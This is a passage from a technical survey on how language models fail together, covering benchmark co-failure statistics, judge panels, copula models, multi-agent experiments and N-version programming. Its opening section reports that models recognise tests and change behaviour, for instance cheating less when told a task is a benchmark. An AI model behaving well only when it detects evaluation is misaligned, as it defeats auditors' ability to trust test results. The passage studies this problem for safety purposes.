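The problem is worse if one cue, such as an artificial file system, shows the model that every run is a test. Every run then measures b, and more runs reveal nothing about a. Kaur makes the same point in terms of information, arguing that if a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is under test, all the test results together can reveal no more about its safety than that policy does. A real test suite may fall somewhere in between, since *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that awareness varies from prompt to prompt.

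The common cause can hide joint failures among copies of one model. If every copy responds to the same cue, all of them may behave well in the test and then misbehave in deployment, where the cue is missing. The test would show no joint failures, however many copies the auditor ran together.

The evidence on how much awareness changes behaviour is mixed:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post that calls its results very tentative, added a line to a prompt to say that the task was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.
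- In a passage that Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, quotes from an Anthropic system card, researchers suppressed one internal signal of test awareness and saw a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour. Suppressing other signals had much smaller effects.
- The OpenAI study found a difference in the opposite direction, with success rates 10 to 37 percentage points lower in the test than in real use. Models succeeded in 61% of runs when they correctly guessed what the test measured, but in only 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Infobae reports that the researchers matched test and real cases only approximately.
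- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

A test can therefore overstate or understate the risk, and an auditor cannot assume which. Recognition also makes test results more dependent on each other. If a model recognised half of its test environments and cheated at the two rates that peralice found for Fable 5.2, the results of any two runs in the same environment would have a correlation of 0.11, even if the runs had nothing else in common. With 20 runs per environment, the design effect would be about 3.

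More realistic tests are one possible remedy. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic calls this an active area of work in its 2026 risk report but concedes that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Awareness is also difficult to measure. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that models' rankings can change depending on which model produced the deployment transcripts used for comparison.

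Testers can also suppress the internal signals of awareness, or compare test results with records of real use. Outside auditors often lack both the internal access and the records these checks require.

### Too few joint failures

Joint failures are usually much rarer than failures of a single model, so estimates of their rate are imprecise even when every other assumption holds. Suppose two models each fail on 3% of 1,000 inputs and fail together on two of those inputs. The exact 95% interval for the joint failure rate runs from 0.02% to 0.72%. It includes both 0.09%, the rate expected if the failures were independent, and a rate eight times as high.

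The sample is even smaller for estimating how many of the first model's failures the second would catch, because only the inputs on which the first model fails are relevant, about 30 in this example. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, shows how much the choice of interval matters with so few cases. For a classifier that detects 88% of 30 cases, the standard textbook interval runs from 76% to almost 100%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate in small samples, runs from 72% to 96%.

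In Anglin's simulations, the textbook interval and the simplest bootstrap were the least accurate, and their 95% intervals sometimes contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. This bootstrap fails completely when the data contain no joint failures, because every resample also contains none and the interval has zero width. Anglin recommends several alternatives, including the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals and a bootstrap that adds a few artificial successes and failures to the data.

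Clustering reduces the effective size of an already small sample. Anglin finds that an accurate interval for grouped texts must adjust for both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of groups. With 12 families of prompts, an analyst would typically use 11 degrees of freedom, which makes the interval about 12% wider than the usual normal formula does.

A targeted search can provide more evidence than a larger random sample. Kaur considers a red-team campaign that would find a harmful behaviour 90% of the time in an unsafe model and 10% of the time in an acceptable one. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide the same evidence, if the harm rate is 0.1% in an unsafe model and 0.05% in an acceptable one. Testers have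 to establish the 90% figure by trying the campaign on a model known to have the behaviour, and the figure will be too high if the model under test detects the campaign and that reference model does not. The campaign counts as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the testers choose each prompt based on the earlier answers.

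## Benchmark studies of models that fail together

Public benchmarks provide a lot of data on joint failures because many models answer the same questions. The results form a table with a row for each question, a column for each model, and a pass or fail in each cell. Most studies report statistics about pairs of models. A few also count the questions that every model fails, which makes it possible to check how well the pairwise statistics predict that count.

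### Wrong answers in common

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job application screening task. For the leaderboards, they calculated how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong options at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

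Models from the same provider or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. But on the HELM leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

This agreement rate does not show how often two models fail together. It could be 60% both for a pair that fails together on 22% of questions and for a pair that fails together on 1%, although the models in the second pair would be much better backups for each other.

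Simple agreement between models has a different problem, which is that accurate models often agree just because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a statistic called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer, calculated from the probability that each assigns to every option. Expected agreement is that chance for two independent models with the same accuracies whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%, of them. If they agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42. Across more than 100 open-weight models, Goel and colleagues found that the average CAPA between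 similarly capable models from different developers rose with capability.

Some wrong options attract more models than others, so two models can make the same mistake more often than they would if errors were spread evenly. Tieman and Markou (2026) adjust for this in a preprint, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They ran 38 models five times on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question drew models to the same wrong answer. Agreement beyond that estimate averaged about 0.14, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. They then compared this excess with how similar the two models' answers to open-ended questions were. When they measured similarity by meaning, the excess was the same for similar and dissimilar pairs. When they measured it by how well the texts compressed together, after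 adjusting for character frequencies, the excess fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) goes beyond pairs of models and reports that 37 models all failed on 160 of the roughly 12,000 questions (about 1.3%) in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question. If the models had chosen wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one on a typical question. On one question, all 37 models gave the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. An error in the answer key could produce the same pattern, so unanimity alone does not prove that the models share a flaw.

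### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Developers sometimes ask several models to judge the same output and take a majority vote, hoping the judges' mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with their most common label.

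The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, and the average φ between their errors was 0.391. Dividing the number of judges by the design effect gives the panel's effective number:

effective number = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

By this measure, nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. At this correlation, a panel of any size would provide no more information than about 2.6 independent judges.

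All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such items would be about 0.04. The judges gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items and were right on 290, so on the other 29 they all gave the same wrong label. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the effective numbers were 2.35 and 2.48, and the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

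An effective number depends only on pairs, so it does not determine the all-fail rate. If we treated Kohli's panel as 2.18 independent judges with the same average error rate, we would expect all of them to be wrong on about 86 items instead of 51.

It does not determine the accuracy of a majority vote either, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) points out. The paper's main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two styles of prompt each. In each of 1,133 cases, the judges chose which of two responses was better. The average correlation between their errors was 0.206, so the panel had an effective number of 3.51.

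Hossain and colleagues also tested stronger judges on 400 of these comparisons:

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, one prompt style | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

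The three frontier judges came from different companies, but their errors were the most correlated. Their panel was also the most accurate, because each judge made few errors. The mixed panel had a much higher effective number but was slightly less accurate.

### Sixty-seven models on the same problems

In a June 2026 preprint, Chen compared the all-fail rate of 67 chat models with the rate predicted from pairs of models. The models came from 21 providers and ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open-weight models. The main test was MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems without answer options, which a program can grade. All 67 models failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model answered, an all-fail rate of 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

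A Gaussian copula with one correlation for the whole pool predicts an all-fail rate of 2.1%. With a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs, it predicts 2.3%. Both rates correspond to seven or eight problems that every model fails, but every model failed on 17. The observed rate is about 2.5 times the single-correlation prediction, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4. A Clayton copula, which gives joint failures more weight, predicts 2.6%, which is still too low.

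Chen attributes the excess to a common shock. On a maths benchmark, this could be a type of problem that none of the models can solve. But an error in the answer key, or a grader that rejects a correct answer because of its format, would also make every model fail. About ten problems with such errors would account for the whole gap. Chen found and corrected one grading fault, which had shifted one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. The pool also excluded models built for extended reasoning, which might have solved some of the 17 problems.

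Chen repeated the analysis on other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Answer format | Models | Questions that all models failed | Observed rate ÷ single-correlation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Free response | 67 | 17 of 330 | 2.5 |
| MATH-Hard | Free response | 67 | 13 of 298 | 8.3 |
| Competitive programming | Working code | 18 | 5 of 63 | 3.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | – |
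| GPQA-Diamond | Free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | – |

Joint failures were slightly less common on MATH-Hard than on MATH-500, with an all-fail rate of 4.4%. The ratio on MATH-Hard was still 8.3 because the correlation between models was also lower, which made the predicted rate much lower. With the same correlation as on MATH-500, the ratio would be 3.3.

The programming test is less vulnerable to grading errors, because Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. But its ratio is based on only five joint failures, and the 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.2. Using a separate correlation for each pair lowers the ratio from 3.1 to 1.7.

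Chen also drew random subsets of the 67 models, 60 at each size, and found that the ratio on MATH-500 rose from 1.0 for two models to 2.5 for the full pool. It starts at 1.0 because the copula is exact for pairs. The increase comes from the same 17 problems, so it is not independent evidence of a common shock. Every model fails all 17, so the observed rate cannot drop below 5.2% for any subset, while the predicted rate keeps falling as the subset grows.

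### The wrong correlation and a gap of 32 times

An earlier version of Chen's analysis gave the gap on MATH-500 as 32 times instead of 2.5 times. The error came from using φ as the correlation in the Gaussian copula. The copula requires the correlation between the models' hidden scores, which is usually higher than φ.

The *tetrachoric correlation*, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1900, estimates this hidden correlation from a co-failure table:

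1. For each model, find the threshold below which a standard normal score falls as often as the model fails. With failure rates p₁ and p₂, the thresholds are t₁ = Φ⁻¹(p₁) and t₂ = Φ⁻¹(p₂), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.
2. Find the correlation ρ at which both scores fall below their thresholds as often as both models fail:

P(Z₁ < t₁ and Z₂ < t₂) = p₁₂

Here Z₁ and Z₂ are standard normal scores with correlation ρ. In the earlier example of two models that each fail on 10% of questions and both fail on 5%, φ is 0.44, but the tetrachoric correlation is about 0.74. An analyst who set ρ to 0.44 in the copula would predict that both models fail on only 2.9% of questions, instead of the 5% in the data used to fit it.

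The error grows quickly with the number of models. On MATH-500, the average φ was 0.53 and the average tetrachoric correlation was 0.78. For 67 models, a correlation of 0.53 gives a predicted all-fail rate of 0.16%, and 0.78 gives 2.1%. Matching the observed 5.2% would require a correlation of about 0.89. φ is still correct for calculating a panel's effective number, which concerns the variance of the pass/fail results themselves.

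Even the correct method gave inconsistent correlations for the 67 models. Chen estimated each pair's tetrachoric correlation separately, and no set of 67 normal scores can have all the resulting correlations at once. Sampling error can cause this inconsistency. Chen replaced the estimates with the closest set of correlations that such scores can have, which lowered the average from 0.78 to 0.74. This reduces the predicted all-fail rate, so it may explain part of the remaining gap.

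### How answer options hide joint failures

The answer format affects how often models all fail the same question on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Chen tested 52 models on 130 of the questions with four answer options each and found no question that all of them failed, though the 95% interval for the all-fail rate extends to about 3%. Chen then removed the options and gave the questions to 18 models, with a panel of five models judging the answers. All 18 models failed 10 of the 79 questions with complete results (12.7%, 95% interval 6.2% to 22.0%).

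Guessing explains much of the difference. If 52 models guess independently on a four-option question, the chance that all of them miss is 0.75⁵², or about 3 in 10 million. So a question that no model can solve will almost never appear as a joint failure, unless every model picks the same wrong option. The free-response pool was smaller, which makes joint failures more likely, but even 18 models guessing among four options would all miss only 0.6% of the time. With ten options, as on many MMLU-Pro questions, 37 guessing models would all miss 2% of the time.

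The free-response result depends on how strictly the panel judges. All 18 models failed together on 3 of the 79 questions if one judge's approval is enough for an answer to count as correct, and on 19 if approval must be unanimous. Average accuracy for the 11 models that took both versions also fell, from 66% with answer options to 51% without them. An auditor who needs the all-fail rate for a deployment where users ask open questions should therefore not rely on a multiple-choice test.

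### Studies in which pairs work well

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about the Gaussian copula in their preprint *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. They turned each of 4,183 questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam benchmark, into two true/false questions, one about the correct answer and one about a wrong answer. They ran 12 models on the resulting 8,366 questions.

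For each pair of models, the researchers found the hidden correlation that reproduced the pair's joint failure rate, as the tetrachoric method does. These correlations averaged 0.55. They then simulated results from the fitted copula and compared them with the real results, counting how many of the 12 models failed each question. The two distributions matched closely, including for the rare questions that nine or more models failed. This comparison tests the copula because matching every pair's joint failure rate does not guarantee matching these counts.

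A copula can also be useful for predicting votes even if it underestimates the all-fail rate. Turkmen and colleagues prove that in their model, with equal correlations between models, the error rate of the best possible vote approaches

Φ( Φ⁻¹(error rate of one model) / √ρ )

as the number of models grows. If each model is wrong 25% of the time and ρ is 0.55, this limit is about 18%. The all-fail rate in the same model approaches zero. A small mistake about the most difficult questions can therefore matter a great deal for the all-fail rate but very little for a vote.

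Another preprint, Donghwan Kim's *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), examines which statistics predict whether voting helps. Kim tested every group of two, three or four models from a pool of 30 on 356 MMLU-Pro questions. A majority vote beat the group's best member in only about 10% of the three-model groups. After adjusting for the best member's accuracy and the group's average accuracy, Kim found a rank correlation of −0.43 between the rate at which pairs fail together and the gain from voting. The all-fail rate had a much weaker association with the gain.

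This result is compatible with Chen's, because a vote and an all-fail rate depend on different parts of the joint distribution. In a group of three models, let q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities that exactly two and all three are wrong, as in Chen's proof. The average rate at which two members are both wrong is then d = (q₂ + 3q₃)/3. The vote fails when at least two members are wrong, which gives

P(vote fails) = q₂ + q₃ = 3d − 2q₃

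As in the earlier three-output example, a higher all-fail rate makes the vote *more* accurate when the pairwise rate stays the same. But groups with a high all-fail rate also tend to have a high pairwise rate, and a higher pairwise rate makes the vote less accurate. These opposing effects could explain why the all-fail rate predicts voting gains poorly.

Developers can also use measurements on pairs of models to choose a small team. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes a method that selects three models from a pool of 11, using their accuracy, the association between their errors, and differences in the probabilities they assign to each option. It measures association with Yule's Q, the odds ratio rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Across seven benchmarks, the selected teams averaged 75.5% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for teams chosen by accuracy alone. The improvement is modest,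 but it required no data on groups larger than two.

### Does pool size explain the disagreement?

Chen and Turkmen et al. both calibrated Gaussian copulas to how often pairs of models failed together, but only Chen found that the copula clearly underestimated joint failures. One difference between the studies is that Chen tested 67 models and Turkmen et al. tested 12.

In 2006, Elad Schneidman, Michael Berry, Ronen Segev and William Bialek took up a similar question in neuroscience when they studied which cells in the retina fire together within short windows of time. They fitted a *pairwise maximum entropy model*, which matches the cells' firing rates and pairwise correlations but assumes no further structure. For groups of about ten cells, the model captured around 90% of the total correlation. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, yet a model that treated the cells as independent was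 wrong by orders of magnitude about how often some firing patterns occurred.

In 2009, Yasser Roudi, Sheila Nirenberg and Peter Latham showed that a pairwise model's good fit to a small group of cells may be little evidence of how well it fits a large one. If the group produces far less than one spike per time window on average, windows with three or more spikes are very rare, so a pairwise model will fit well whatever the higher-order structure. In this range, the model's error relative to that of an independent model grows in proportion to the number of cells.

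In a benchmark, the number of models that fail on a question corresponds to the number of spikes. The 12 models on MedMCQA had accuracies of 66% to 83%, so on average between two and four failed on each question. A pairwise model fits automatically only when this average is much lower, so the good fit is informative about those 12 models. It does not show that a pairwise model would fit 67 models equally well.

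Kohli's nine judges provide another check on a small pool. A Gaussian copula with their average error rate and average φ, which converts to a hidden correlation of about 0.59, predicts that all nine will be wrong on 50 of the 1,000 items and all right on 282. The observed counts were 51 and 290. The pairwise correlations are thus enough to explain why the panel failed together much more often than independent judges would.

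A common shock could still be present in a small pool without being noticeable. Suppose each model fails on 24% of questions, including 3% on which a shock makes every model fail. Let the other failures follow a Gaussian copula with a hidden correlation of 0.74. An analyst who fits a single Gaussian copula to pairs will find a correlation of about 0.78, as Chen did on MATH-500, and will predict these all-fail rates:

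| Models in the pool | True all-fail rate | Prediction from pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.7% | 15.7% | 1.0 |
| 12 | 6.6% | 5.5% | 1.2 |
| 67 | 4.2% | 2.3% | 1.8 |

With 12 models, many joint failures come from ordinary hard questions, which the copula accounts for well. A 1,000-question test could easily miss the difference between 6.6% and 5.5%. With 67 models, most joint failures come from the shock, and the same test would probably detect the gap.

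Pool size could therefore account for the disagreement, but answer format probably contributes too. Chen's 52 models had no joint failures on multiple-choice GPQA, despite the large pool. The MedMCQA questions were true/false, so a model guessing at random would be right half the time. The two studies also differ in subject and models, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of pool size and answer format.

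A better test would compare pools of different sizes on the same questions, both with and without answer options. Data for part of this test already exist in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, which provides the pass/fail results of 71 models on 13,868 multiple-choice questions. This is about 40 times as many questions as in Chen's MATH-500 analysis, so it would give a much more precise estimate of the all-fail rate for a large pool.

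### Hard questions and shared flaws

Models can fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are hard, and every model fails on 45% of the hard questions and 5% of the easy ones. Suppose also that the models fail independently within each group. Each model then fails on 25% of all questions, and any two fail together on 10.25%, compared with 6.25% if their failures were independent across all questions. The correlation φ is 0.21, even though the models share no flaw beyond failing more often on the same hard questions.

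The cause of a shared failure affects what an operator can do about it, but not how often a backup fails on this mix of questions. Replacing one model may help if the two share a flaw from their training, but it will help less if the question is ambiguous or too hard for every available model.

Kohli tried to separate the two explanations by using disagreement among the human labellers to measure difficulty. Shuffling each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty reduced the average φ from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way explained only a small part of the correlation. However, an item on which people agree can still be hard for a language model. The judges also tended to err in the same direction, with "contradiction" making up about half of the wrong answers on items that all nine got wrong.

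Hossain and colleagues instead measured difficulty by how the weaker, open-weight judges performed. Adjusting for it left the average correlation between frontier judges almost unchanged on one dataset, at 0.47, and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But on the first dataset, the errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, so the open-weight judges' failures are a poor measure of what frontier judges find difficult. Adjusting for the frontier judges' own failures would remove the shared errors being studied.

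The results of these studies can all be explained without coordination. The models answered without seeing one another's answers and had no common goal that joint failure would serve. On about one maths problem in twenty, all 67 of Chen's models failed. A similar rate of joint failure among deployed agents would not, on its own, be evidence that they were working together.

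## Experiments that change what the agents share

Benchmark results show how often models fail together but not why, because the models differ in many ways at once. An experimenter can change one suspected cause and keep the rest the same. If two agents fail together because they run the same model, giving one of them a different model should make joint failures less common.

### Swapping one of two models

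Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a limit. In each task, one agent handed its output to a second. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The second ran Mistral Small again, Mistral's smaller Ministral 8B, or Google's Gemma 3 12B, with 6,000 tasks for each. Code checked the outputs against fixed rules, so no judge model could add shared errors. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, sample sizes and main statistic before collecting the results.

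| | Same model | Different model, same vendor | Different vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent fails | 39.4% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Second agent fails | 37.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% |
| Both fail | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Both fail, as a share of tasks where either fails | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |

Two copies of Mistral Small both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which either failed. Replacing the second copy with Ministral cut the odds ratio from 784 to 131, a much larger drop than sampling error could explain. Using Gemma instead, which comes from a different vendor, gave 107, which is not clearly lower than 131. The researchers had predicted that changing the vendor would reduce the association further, and they report that this prediction failed.

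In a handoff, though, the first agent's mistake can cause the second agent's. A smaller run with xAI's Grok 4.5 as the first agent suggests that this happened often. Grok failed on only 1.7% of 1,901 tasks, and Mistral Small, working from Grok's output, failed on 5.9%, compared with 37.2% when it worked from the output of another Mistral Small. The 90.0% figure therefore probably reflects errors passed from the first agent to the second as well as weaknesses the two copies share.

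Two secondary designs avoid this problem because their agents never see one another's output. In the parallel design, two agents work side by side, and the system succeeds if either agent does. In the voting design, three agents work separately, and the system succeeds if at least two of them do. In the voting design, two copies of Mistral Small both failed on 82.5% of the tasks on which either failed, so copies fail together even without a handoff.

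The next table shows how many times smaller the odds ratio became after each change, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Design | Changing the model, same vendor | Changing the vendor as well |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 6.0 (4.0 to 9.0) | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.7) |
| Three agents with a vote | 3.4 (1.8 to 6.2) | 1.6 (0.96 to 3.0) |
| Two agents in parallel | 5.2 (3.2 to 8.5) | 1.6 (1.05 to 2.6) |

Changing the model had a large effect in every design. All three estimates for changing the vendor point to a small reduction, and their simple weighted average is a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 1.1 to 1.8. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat the vendor result as a null because their statistics conflict in two of the designs, but a small benefit is still possible. The experiment cannot settle the question because it used only one model from each vendor as the replacement.

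There are also reasons to expect that changing vendors alone would have little effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models. Tieman and Markou likewise warn that counting providers can overstate how diverse a system is, and recommend measuring how the models behave.

The voting design also contains a negative control, a comparison in which nothing should change. Only one of the three agents switched models. The other two ran Mistral Small throughout, so the association between them should have stayed the same across the three conditions, and none of 15 comparisons found a significant difference. The control is useful because the researchers ran the conditions one after another over about four hours, and a change in the provider's servers could have looked like an effect of the model. The control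 is not very precise. In one comparison, the interval includes a twofold change in the odds ratio, which is smaller than the effect of changing the model but larger than the apparent effect of changing the vendor.

A fixed formula assigned tasks to each condition, which works much like random sampling from the same source. Together with the control, this supports the causal claim that swapping these models made the agents' failures less strongly associated on these tasks. It does not show which difference between the models was responsible, because Ministral is also weaker than Mistral Small. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that a better test would use two different models that fail equally often.

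### Why dependence helps a chain and harms a backup

The covariance formulas given earlier imply that a tendency to fail together helps a chain and harms a backup. The same-model condition shows the size of both effects:

| | If failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| Exactly one succeeds | 47.3% | 4.0% |
| Both fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |

The individual failure rates are the same in both columns. Joint failures and joint successes are each 21.6 percentage points more common than under independence, and this difference is the covariance.

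Multiplying the two agents' success rates would predict that a chain of them works on 38.1% of tasks, but it works on 59.7%. The agents tend to fail on the same tasks, so there are fewer tasks where one fails and the other succeeds.

The first agent alone fails on 39.4% of tasks. If the second copy served as a backup and failed independently, it would cut this to 14.6%, but with the observed overlap the rate falls only to 36.3%. An operator who multiplied the failure rates would expect the backup to catch about 63% of the first agent's failures, when it catches 8%. (The second agent in this condition was not a real backup, since it worked from the first agent's output, so these figures illustrate the calculation rather than measure how well a backup would do.)

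### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers ran experiments of this kind decades before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs every version and takes a majority vote. Reliability calculations for this method relied on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

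Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The tests differed between versions so that they would not remove the same fault from all of them. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs, which they estimated to equal about twenty years of use.

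Let P be the probability that at least two versions fail on the same input if failures are independent, which follows from the individual failure rates. If this happens on K of n inputs, the test statistic is

z = (K − nP) / √( nP(1 − P) )

At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the experiment, calculates that 127 would be expected if the versions failed independently. The resulting z was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. The versions were individually very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs.

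Three or more versions failed together on 704 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, three or more would be expected to fail together less than once in the million inputs.

Programmers at different universities still made the same mistakes. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. One version failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times. The first version failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

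Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one program. They claimed that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works. Some supporters of the method criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

A theory that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 explains how programs written separately can fail together. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x, and let p be its average over all inputs. Then

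P(two versions both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to versions written by two different methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. When it is negative, two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. Changing what the authors share therefore helps to the extent that it changes which inputs they find difficult.

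### Coding agents repeat the experiment

For their repeat of this experiment, Ron and colleagues combined 23 models, each running in one of five coding tools, with three programming languages.

| | 1986 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Students | Coding agents |
| Versions that passed the first 200 tests | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed afterwards | 6 | 27 |
| Random inputs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
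| Inputs on which at least two versions should fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which at least two versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| z | 100.5 | 29.2 |

The coding agents' versions failed less often than the students', but their failures were not independent either. Shape of Code notes that the formula for z uses an approximation that is poor for very rare failures, but that the gap here is too large for this to matter.

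Using different languages did little to stop versions from failing on the same inputs. In each of Python, Rust and Pascal, at least two versions failed together on 419 inputs. Of the 146 pairs of versions in different languages for which φ could be calculated, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the coding tool helped somewhat more. Among all pairs for which φ could be calculated, 65% of those from the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different tools. Since different tools mostly ran different models, this comparison cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the model.

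A majority vote still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, which averaged 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for a single version. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor version, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged 173 failures. If all the versions had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures.

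The published counts fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 versions all fail on the same 419 inputs. There are 5,406 groups of three that contain at least two of those 18, and if each of these groups fails 419 times, the average over all groups is 131, which matches the reported figure. In this pattern, failures would fall only slowly as groups grew, and random groups of five would still average about 111.

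### What different models add to a vote

The launch-interceptor experiments use one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, with twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest. To measure how much a vote helped, they calculated

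effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members)

Here reliability means the chance of passing every test for a problem. An effectiveness of 1 means the vote achieves the whole gain expected under independence, and 0 means it achieves none.

| What the programs share | Three programs | Five programs |
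|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two different styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models made the most difference, and changing the prompt made very little, even when the change was a request for an unconventional solution. This agrees with Bhardwaj and colleagues' finding that changing the model weakens the association. Votes with different models still achieved less than half the gain expected under independence. Overall, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

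The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 in votes of three and 0.69 in votes of five. But low correlation does not guarantee the best system. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. An operator might do better by using the strongest model alone than by adding a weaker one for diversity.

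Different failures can also have the same cause. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but manual inspection traced most of them to the mistake of relying on a grid's dimensions instead of how its values were arranged. Counting joint failures on a particular set of tests can miss such a shared flaw. It can also overstate shared flaws, since some tests are harder for every program. Nogueira and colleagues analysed edge cases separately to reduce this problem and found that failures were even more strongly associated there.

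### Results for three or more agents

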